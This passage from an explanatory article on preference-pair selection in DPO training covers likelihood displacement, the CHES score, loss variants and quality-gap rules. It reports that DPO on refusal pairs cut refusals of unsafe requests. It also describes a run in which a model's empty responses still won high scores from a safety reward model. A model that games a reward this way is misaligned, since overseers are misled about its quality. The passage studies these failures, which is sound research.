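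Shared opening tokens cancel for the same reason. Take the responses "The total is 12 apples" and "The total is 15 apples", and treat each word or number as one token. The first three tokens follow the same text in both responses, so they have the same probabilities and contribute nothing to the gradient. The numbers differ, so they do contribute. The word "apples" appears in both responses but follows different text, so its contributions are similar but don't cancel exactly.

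When the two responses are nearly the same, the whole margin has to come from a few tokens. In Choi and colleagues' setup, a pair loses most of its influence once the gap between the two log-likelihoods has moved by 8 units. If that change is split between two tokens, each moves by 4 units, which changes a probability ratio by a factor of about 55. Training makes these changes by adjusting the same parameters the model uses for all its other text.

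This explains why training on a close pair can be disruptive. The chosen response becomes less likely for a different reason, which is how a model computes its probabilities.

### A three-token example

Before it predicts a token, a language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its output vector. To score a token, the model takes the inner product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then takes the exponential of every score and rescales these values so that they add up to one.

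Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and training changes only one number in the hidden state. The chosen response is "No" and the rejected response is "Never". Their output vectors have the values −1 and −2 in the position corresponding to that number. The difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, so increasing the number makes "No" more likely relative to "Never".

If the hidden state moves by 0.5 in that direction, each token's score changes by 0.5 times its output value. The token's probability is multiplied by the exponential of that change and then rescaled.

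| Token | Output value | Probability before | Multiplied by | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.10 | 2.72 | 0.34 |

The chosen response, "No", was 8 times as likely as the rejected response, "Never", and is now 13 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" has become less likely than it was before, and the probability of "Yes" has more than tripled. The output values for "No" and "Never" are both negative, so moving the hidden state away from "Never" also moves it away from "No".

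With "Yes" as the rejected response, the hidden state would move the other way. A step of 0.5 would put "No" at 0.81, "Never" at 0.17 and "Yes" at 0.02. The probability of the chosen token, "No", would rise slightly, but most of the probability that "Yes" lost would go to "Never", which has nearly the same meaning as "No".

Real training also changes the output vectors, which the example leaves out. This pushes the chosen token, "No", upwards, so whether "No" falls overall depends on whether this effect is larger than the one in the example.

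### Experiments with single-token responses

Razin and colleagues found this kind of displacement in real models. They used statements from the Persona dataset, to which the model responds with one token for agreement or disagreement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

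| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
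| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The other forms differ only in capitalisation or in a space before the word. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when probability shifts from the chosen response to equally good ones, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

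The largest fall in the table was for Llama's "Yes", even though "Yes" and "No" are opposites, so displacement also occurs when the two responses differ in meaning. That fall was benign, but the harmful shifts in these examples occurred when the responses had similar meanings.

Displacement does not require limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or supervised fine-tuning before DPO, although other researchers had blamed it on these factors. It happened in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair of single-token responses. It also happened without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a loss that targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Training repeatedly on one prompt is an extreme test, so these runs show that displacement is possible but not how common it is.

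### Why the chosen token falls

Razin and colleagues derive the conditions for a fall. Write a and b for the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, p and q for their probabilities, h for the hidden state and ⟨a, b⟩ for an inner product. At any moment in training on a single pair, the chosen token's log-likelihood changes in proportion to

(1 − p)|a|² + q|b|² + (1 − p + q)(|h|² − ⟨a, b⟩) − Σ p_z ⟨z, a − b⟩

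where the sum runs over every other token, with output vector z and probability p_z. The term with |h|² comes from changes in the output vectors. Without it, the three-token example gives 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2, so "No" falls.

The result can be negative when ⟨a, b⟩ is large, which means that the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. It can also be negative when a probable third token has an output vector that points in the direction of a − b.

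A second theorem shows that the other tokens gain the most probability when their output vectors align with a − b. Subtracting the vectors removes much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction can be unrelated to that meaning or even point towards its opposite.

This account depends on the hidden state moving. An earlier hypothesis attributed displacement to a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the rejected response shifts probability to whatever is already likely. Its proponents analysed a model with a fixed hidden state and single-token responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability can never fall in that setting, because the upward push on it offsets the squeezing.

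### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden state for every token. To analyse this case, Razin and colleagues assume that training proceeds in tiny steps and can move each hidden state freely. Real networks can't move hidden states freely, because the same parameters produce them all, but the assumption makes the mathematics manageable.

The resulting theorem adds inner products between hidden states to the effects of the output vectors. The products between the chosen and rejected responses mostly push the chosen response down. Those within the chosen response mostly push it up. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, and most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked. Setting them all to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

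CHES = ⟨H_C, H_R⟩ − |H_C|²

H_C is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H_R is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means a greater risk of displacement.

Suppose the hidden states have two numbers and H_C is (3, 1).

| H_R | Calculation | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), a different direction | 3 − 10 | −7 |
| (3, 0), a similar direction | 9 − 10 | −1 |
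| (3, 1), the same sum | 10 − 10 | 0 |
| (6, 2), the same direction but twice as large | 20 − 10 | 10 |

The last row shows that length affects the score. A longer rejected response adds more hidden states to H_R, which tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums with averages.

### Why edit distance predicted so little

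Before CHES, researchers had linked displacement to small edit distances. Pal and colleagues, who devised the DPO-Positive loss, had shown in controlled settings that pairs differing by only a few tokens could cause it. Edit distance depends only on the two texts, whereas CHES also depends on the model's hidden states, which can be similar even when two refusals use different words.

Razin and colleagues compared the two measures on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. They ranked its pairs by CHES and took five groups of 512, one each from the bottom, the top, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate model on each group and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of that group's chosen responses. Then they repeated the test with pairs ranked by edit distance.

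The CHES ranking matched the outcome exactly. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs. They became less likely after training on higher-scoring pairs, and the fall grew with each step up the ranking. When pairs were grouped by edit distance instead, chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few falls were small. The inner product of the responses' final hidden states was no better a predictor than edit distance. Experiments with another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO gave similar results.

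Length may explain part of CHES's success. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in the top-scoring pairs and tended to be shorter in the bottom-scoring pairs. The ranking used CHES without length normalisation, and neither alternative measure was designed to capture which response was longer. Ranking the pairs by difference in length alone would show how much the hidden states add.

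These results are consistent with the earlier finding. A small edit can cause displacement, especially in a dataset where every pair differs by a few tokens. In a general dataset, though, edit distance is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause displacement.

### Training on refusals that led to fewer refusals

To test the consequences for safety, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model generate two responses per prompt, using prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model classified each response as refusing or complying, and they always preferred a refusal to a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

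The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training with DPO, the models refused far less often:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on separate test prompts were similar. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops, because none of the training was meant to make the models more helpful.

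The two refusals in a pair are close in meaning, like "No" and "Never". The differences between them have little to do with refusing, so training on the pair can move probability from both to a response that complies. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause this shift.

Repetition across prompts could make the problem worse, because a response such as a stock refusal might be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that such contradictions can add to the fall.

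The length-normalised CHES scores fit this explanation. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates still fell. Refusal rates also fell when they trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, which is less surprising because every chosen response complied with an unsafe request.

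Displacement is probably less harmful in ordinary instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and the lost probability can go to another good one. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest this may be why several earlier teams found that DPO weakened mathematical reasoning.

### Removing the risky pairs

When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

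Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. More varied responses may therefore make filtering unnecessary.

A simpler filter might also have worked. The pairs with low CHES scores tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, and the judge's labels already identified those pairs. Removing every pair with two refusals or two compliant answers would test whether CHES adds anything beyond the labels. Hidden states may be more useful in general instruction data, which lacks these categories, but Razin and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

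For mathematical problems, teams can compare final answers. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, cleaned the 3,000 pairs of Light-R1, a public reasoning dataset in which some pairs contained the same response twice. They removed repeated problems and any pair whose responses reached the same final answer, which left 1,659 pairs. To replace the pairs they removed, they had a small reasoning model attempt 5,000 other problems and used its wrong solutions as rejected responses. This added 2,475 pairs and brought the total to 4,134.

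Removing exact duplicates should matter little, since they produce no gradient. Comparing the answers is more useful, because a pair with two correct or two equally wrong answers can't teach the model which answer is right. This check still lets through two nearly identical solutions if their final numbers differ. Such pairs were probably rare in the new dataset, since DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, put only 59 of the 4,134 pairs in the category for wrong solutions that closely resemble the correct one. The team compared training methods on the cleaned data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the cleaning.

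### Protecting the chosen response

Another remedy is to keep the pairs and add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to directly raise the probability of the chosen responses. When Razin and colleagues did this in the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate more.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting level. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used it to train a Polish-language model. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

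loss = −log σ(β · [(C − C₀) − (R − R₀)] − λ · max(0, C₀ − C))

with β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5.

In the earlier worked example, the chosen response fell by 2 units and the rejected one by 10. The first part is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and the penalty is 2.5 × 2 = 5, which gives a loss of 4.61. If the chosen response had not changed and the rejected one had fallen by 8, the difference would be the same, but the loss would be 0.51.

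The penalty also changes the direction of training. Once the chosen response's probability falls below its starting level, the coefficient of ∇C is 2.55, while that of ∇R remains 0.05. The two gradients therefore no longer nearly cancel in a close pair, and training mainly raises the chosen response's probability back towards its starting level.

Ociepa and colleagues tried plain DPO and several other methods before settling on DPO-Positive. They also discarded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart on a scale of 0 to 10, and annotators reviewed the rest, so it's unclear from the finished model how much of the benefit came from DPO-Positive's penalty and how much from better data.

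### Changes to the loss in 2026

Several newer methods change how training treats the two responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called SquaredPO, which replaces DPO's constant β with one that depends on the response. It divides β by the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. If the chosen response becomes half as likely as it was under the reference model, its β doubles.

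One reason for displacement, where training makes chosen responses less likely, is a weakness in the theory behind DPO. The DPO loss remains the same if the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only to responses in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best policy for that weaker objective makes every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at least e ≈ 2.7 times less likely. SquaredPO uses a different penalty that removes this reason for displacement, but it does not guarantee that displacement will stop.

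The formula also makes pairs lose their influence much sooner than in plain DPO, which may be just as important. SquaredPO increases β for the rejected response as that response's log-probability falls. With the paper's starting β of 0.01 and an unchanged chosen response, a fall of about 4.5 units produces a margin of 4, whereas plain DPO would need a fall of 400 units.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries after different numbers of passes through the data.

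| Passes | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from repeated training, but it barely improved on the original model. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead here and on AlpacaEval, although Pipano and colleagues had not tuned the settings for SquaredPO.

The chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell during the first pass became less likely again in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.21% did.

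Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty for changes in the combined probability of the two responses. Their method, N-DPO, first takes the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, so that length matters less. With c and r for the policy's means and c₀ and r₀ for the reference model's, the penalty is

λ · (log[(c + r) / (c₀ + r₀)])²

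In the three-token example, the combined probability of "No" and "Never" fell from 0.90 to 0.66, which gives a penalty of about 0.1λ. Moving probability from "Never" to "No" would incur no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages shifts like the one that raised the probability of "Yes".

Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens account for displacement. After DPO on UltraFeedback, most token log-likelihoods in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had changed by less than 2.5 units. But the largest drop for a single token in each response was typically about 10 units, as large as the drop for the whole rejected response in the earlier worked example. A large drop in a response's total log-likelihood can therefore come from a few tokens while the rest barely change. This may be why DPO often improves a model's writing despite lowering the likelihood of the chosen responses.

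N-DPO reduced the fall in these outlying tokens. For the same Llama model, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval and 9% on general benchmarks.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary preference training for clear pairs and a separate method, ComPO, for ambiguous ones. ComPO makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines the results into an update without computing the gradient of a preference loss on those pairs.

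The three-token example shows how ComPO differs from DPO. In that example, any small movement of the hidden state either raises the probabilities of both "No" and "Never" or lowers both, so none would pass ComPO's test. But ComPO changes the output layer, where adjusting the vector for "No" could make "No" more likely and "Never" less likely.

Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods on models from five families, including higher length-controlled win rates. They treat a pair as ambiguous when its two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. Very different responses can also have similar likelihoods, so ComPO may set aside some pairs that DPO could handle safely.

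### When close matching is still useful

The experiments that favoured matching mostly used pairs that still differed substantially. Even in Huang and Goyal's closest sets and in CLAIR, the two responses differed by hundreds of tokens or more than a thousand characters on average. Choi and colleagues' summaries had at most 50 tokens, and the beam search and greedy versions shared much of their wording. The benefits of moderate matching are therefore compatible with the harm from near-duplicates.

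Matching is also safer when it keeps a real difference in quality. Two polite refusals may be worded very differently but be almost equally good. A correct solution and a copy with one faulty step are closer in wording, but the model needs to learn the difference between them. This is why the distance-calibrated reward margin needs a minimum quality gap. A lack of meaningful differences may also have contributed to the weak results for consecutive ranks in translation.

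The choice of loss may matter more for close pairs. On one version of MixEval-Hard, CLAIR's revisions worked far better with APO-zero, which has a separate term to raise the chosen response's likelihood, than with DPO. Displacement could explain that difference, but the difference nearly disappeared on the other version, so the evidence is weak.

CHES is a poor filter for some of the most useful close pairs. Suppose two solutions are identical until the last token, where one gives the right number and the other a wrong one. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so the hidden states CHES uses are the same for both solutions. The pair therefore scores exactly 0, as two identical responses would, even though its label is clear and its gradient is not zero. The shared opening cancels, so the risk of displacement depends on the output vectors of the two final tokens, as it did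 for "No" and "Never". A filter that keeps only the lowest scores would probably discard this pair. Keeping it and adding a term that protects the chosen response would preserve the correction while limiting that risk.

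## How large the quality gap should be

Best-worst pairing produces the widest quality gap the pool of samples allows, so the gap widens as a team samples more responses. Wider gaps are not always better. In the most thorough test of whether generating more responses helps, larger pools made the trained models worse, mainly because of the responses at the very bottom of the ranking.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tried best-worst pairing with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. They used DPO to train two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning on conversations and the other instruction-tuned by the model's developer. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the ArmoRM reward model scored the responses. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

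None of the models improved steadily. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained a little and then declined, while the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B went up and down. The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.75% before training:

| Samples per prompt | Win rate after best-worst pairing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

### Pairing by position in the reward distribution

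To find out which part of the ranking caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each prompt's 200 samples. They picked the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest- and highest-scoring responses. These seven positions give 21 pairings. The team built a dataset for each pairing and trained all four models on it, producing 84 trained models. Every dataset had one pair per prompt, so the amount of data stayed the same.

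Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with this pairing, about 3 points more than with pairing the best and worst of five samples. It reached only 34.63% when both responses came from the top of the distribution, at μ + 2σ and μ + σ. No pairing made a model worse than it was before training.

The team repeated some of the pairings for this model with 400 samples per prompt. The table adds a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong when the chosen response is at μ + 2σ. The estimate assumes normal distributions and scoring errors as large as the real differences in quality, as in the earlier example of eight responses.

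| Rejected response | Gap from μ + 2σ | Estimated wrong labels | Win rate, chosen at μ + 2σ | Win rate, chosen is the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + σ | 1σ | 24% | 35.15% | 42.32% |
| μ | 2σ | 8% | 46.79% | 48.21% |
| μ − σ | 3σ | 2% | 48.41% | 48.27% |
| μ − 2σ | 4σ | 0.2% | 50.71% | 49.09% |
| Lowest | About 5σ | Under 0.1% | 39.35% | 42.01% |

Wrong labels could explain much of the poor result in the top row. Once the gap reaches 2σ, widening it further brings only small gains, and each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.8 points. The score then drops by 7 to 11 points when the lowest response replaces the one at μ − 2σ. Label noise can't explain that drop, because the labels there should be the most reliable. Widening the gap by only one standard deviation also seems unlikely to cause it, so the lowest responses probably differ from the others in kind.

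Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, again with 200 samples. The win rates were 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the 43.11% for the lowest response. These results add little, because the lowest of 200 normal draws is on average only about 2.7σ below the mean, so the response nearest to μ − 3σ will often be the lowest one.

### The overfitting account

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They recorded the training loss for six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The loss fell further as the gap widened. It barely changed when the rejected response was at μ + 2σ, which suggests that the model could not distinguish the two responses. Best-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but produced a weaker model than pairs with a rejected response at μ − 2σ.

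A low training loss is not enough to show overfitting here, because each curve comes from different data. Pairs that are easy to separate give a low loss whether or not the model has learned anything useful. The loss on held-out best-worst pairs would be a better test.

They also offer a mathematical argument. The highest and lowest of n normal draws lie roughly σ√(2 log n) above and below the mean, so the expected gap is about

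2σ√(2 log n).

They put this gap into the DPO loss in place of the difference in rewards. As n grows, the loss flattens and the learning signal weakens. But the reward model's scores don't appear in the DPO loss, so a wide gap in scores doesn't weaken a pair's signal at the start of training.

A modified version of the argument is more plausible. The worst of several hundred samples may be obviously broken, for example garbled or cut off. A pair containing such a sample would soon carry little weight in training, as Choi and colleagues' pairs with near-random summaries probably did. The model would then have learned too little rather than overfitted. Testing checkpoints during training would help distinguish the two, since an overfitted model should have scored higher earlier.

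The results rule out one other explanation, that best-worst pairing chooses more overrated responses from larger pools. The highest-scoring response worked well when its partner came from μ − 2σ, so the problem is the choice of rejected response.

### Best of all samples against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues turned these findings into a rule. The chosen response is the best of all n samples, and the rejected response is the worst of five picked at random. As n grows, the chosen response gets better while the rejected one stays about as bad.

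With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With Skywork as the reward model instead of ArmoRM, performance rose and then levelled off. Scores on four academic benchmarks did not fall below those of the untrained model.

The team describes the worst of five responses as an effective proxy for one at μ − 2σ, but the match is loose. The lowest of five normal draws averages 1.16σ below the mean and falls below μ − 2σ only about 11% of the time. It would take about 27 draws for the lowest to average 2σ below the mean. The rule probably works because the exact position of the rejected response matters little. Pairing the highest-scoring response with a rejected one at μ − σ gave 48.27%, and pairing it with one at μ − 2σ gave 49.09%.

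The extra samples also take a lot of compute. Drawing 200 samples for each of 60,000 prompts means generating and scoring 12 million responses. Xiao and colleagues compare their 49.1% on AlpacaEval, using 400 samples, with the 48.2% another team reported for DPO using five. The 49.1% matches the figure for pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ − 2σ, so it probably doesn't come from the worst-of-five rule.

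### Raising the minimum gap

Many teams set a minimum gap and accept every pair above it, as Liu and colleagues did for LLM-jp-4. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied this minimum for Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The method's theory treats training as a game between two policies, but in practice it repeats DPO over several rounds with new samples.

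In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several responses to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote one. GPT-4o then scored them all from 0 to 6. Responses that scored at least 5 could be used as the chosen response in a pair, and those that scored far enough below the chosen one could be used as the rejected response. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge. Before training, Llama's win rate was 31.71%.

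| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, which could easily be noise in single runs. Training on the 1,815 pairs that met the highest minimum worked as well as training on the 148,764 that met the lowest. At the batch size used, one pass takes about 57 updates with the smaller set and 4,650 with the larger.

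The gap and the amount of data change together here, so a benefit from wider gaps could be hiding harm from having fewer pairs. Another of the team's experiments suggests that any such harm is small. When they varied the number of samples per prompt from one to seven, the number of pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819, but win rates stayed between 43.90% and 45.96%, with no trend. However, the two experiments used different pipelines, and neither held the number of pairs fixed.

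Very poor rejected responses did no visible harm in this study, unlike in Xiao and colleagues' larger pools, possibly because Tsai and colleagues removed responses containing certain degenerate strings before scoring. That would fit the idea that the lowest-scoring responses are bad training material because their text is broken, not because the quality gap is wide. Tsai and colleagues' pools were also much smaller, so extreme outliers were rarer.

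### Small-gap pairs under a different loss

A minimum quality gap excludes the pairs whose responses are closest in quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that these pairs are still useful if the model is trained on them with a method other than DPO.

They first confirmed that DPO learns less from pairs with small gaps. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in scores, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each set. Win rates were highest for the largest gaps and lowest for the smallest, and the training loss fell faster when the gaps were large. Since the sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain these differences.

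Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. It applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the other 7,387. GPT-4.1 judged the results:

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73% | 10.19% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% |
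| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% | – |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard. It is also very sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the method fine-tunes on 18,653 chosen responses and its length-controlled win rate falls below DPO's. In a test of noisy scores, swapping the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps for the next tenth lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 8.72%.

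Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected response, so the model can't learn from how it differs from the chosen one. The experiment therefore shows that the chosen responses in close pairs can be good examples to imitate late in training, but not that a small preference is informative. Testing whether close pairs have any special value would require fine-tuning on the same number of chosen responses from wide-gap pairs. Part of the gain may also come from shorter answers, because adding the fine-tuning stage raised the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one.

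Two responses can be similar in quality without being near-duplicates. In UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller quality gaps tended to be further apart in an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. They suspect a limitation of the embedding model, but the pattern may be real, since two good answers to an open question can easily differ a lot.

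They also tried filtering this dataset by CHES, the hidden-state score that Razin and colleagues had used to prevent the loss of refusals. Training on all the pairs gave a win rate of 9.37%, while keeping 90% of them gave 8.13% and keeping half gave 6.16%. Removing the pairs most at risk of displacement therefore did not help on general instructions.

### Selection by expected training effect

The quality gap measures how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The policy's gain from a pair depends on this gap and on whether the policy already separates the two responses. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines both factors in one estimate.

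Write q_C and q_R for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. To raise the average score of its output, a policy should make each response more likely in proportion to its score. For two responses, that means moving its parameters along q_C∇C + q_R∇R. A DPO step moves them along β · σ(−m) · (∇C − ∇R). The inner product of these two directions estimates how much the step will improve the policy. If the two gradients are at right angles and have the same squared length K, the estimate simplifies to

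expected effect ≈ K · β · σ(−m) · (q_C − q_R).

This is the quality gap multiplied by the weight that DPO gives the pair, up to a constant. Consider three possible pairs from the same pool:

| Pair | Quality gap | Implicit margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

Selecting by gap alone would pick pair A, which the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, while selecting by the combined score picks pair C, where the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

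The gradients of closely matched responses overlap, so the assumption that they are at right angles is doubtful. If their inner product is ρK, the expected effect is multiplied by 1 − ρ. Two pairs with equal quality gaps and margins can therefore have very different effects.

When training begins, all margins are zero, so the rule reduces to best-worst pairing. Jin and colleagues therefore allow an earlier or auxiliary model to supply the margins. They tested both versions on personalised writing with LLaMA-2-7B. For each prompt, they sampled ten candidates and used ROUGE to measure their word overlap with what the user had written. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

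| Task | Best existing method | Gap alone | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 41.73 | 44.78 | 44.82 |
| Product reviews | 46.37 | 49.64 | 49.87 |
| News headlines | 22.68 | 25.12 | 26.44 |
| Amazon book reviews | 34.12 | 38.29 | 38.56 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the gap, and the weight helps noticeably only for headlines. Both versions had an advantage over existing methods because they selected pairs with the same kind of measure as the test. Selecting new pairs after every pass through the data brought no clear benefit.

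#### Influence on held-out pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the effect of training on a pair without using quality scores. They compute the inner product of the pair's DPO loss gradient and the average gradient over 3,000 validation pairs. If this value, called the influence, is high, a training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

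Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The loss on separate test pairs fell steadily only with the middle third. It rose with the lowest third. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. They conclude that the most influential pairs made the models overfit, with large margins on a few pairs and smaller ones on many others.

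This is better evidence of overfitting than Xiao and colleagues' training curves, because it uses held-out pairs. But influence and quality gap are different quantities, so it doesn't confirm that the widest gaps cause overfitting. The test also measured agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, not the quality of the models' writing.

Zhang and colleagues found that the same pair can help one model and harm another. A judge's scores can't reflect this, because they stay the same whichever model is being trained. Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs on a model with 1 billion parameters took about ten hours. A faster substitute, which combines the implicit margin with the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation pairs, takes five minutes. In wider tests, the team used it to select 50–64% of the data and reported an average gain of 13.58% in win rate over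 training on all of it.

### Active against random selection

Every rule that uses a quality gap needs scores for the candidates. If labels are expensive, a team may have to choose which pairs to label before it knows their gaps. Active selection uses the policy's own probabilities to look for the most informative pairs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared an active method for selecting pairs with random choice in online DPO. The active method selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by the low log-likelihood of its own samples. From the responses to those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. Both methods had the same labelling budget and ran for 625 training steps with each of three random seeds. The outcome measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

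Across 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17. It won every comparison that used GPT-5 models as judges for Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection was also about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training instead of 9.

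Active selection helped most where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with a weak reward model, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.35 points with random pairs and 0.39 with active selection. But active selection didn't reliably protect accuracy. With the same reward model on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points with active selection and gained 1.11 with random pairs. With three seeds, one collapsed run can determine the average.

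Win rates alone would have hidden some of these failures. In one Gemma-2B run, the model ended up producing only empty responses, yet a safety reward model scored them higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

DPO gives little weight to a pair with a large margin if the judge and the policy agree about it, which suggests why this method may have struggled. It would then use much of its budget on pairs that Jin and colleagues' rule would avoid.

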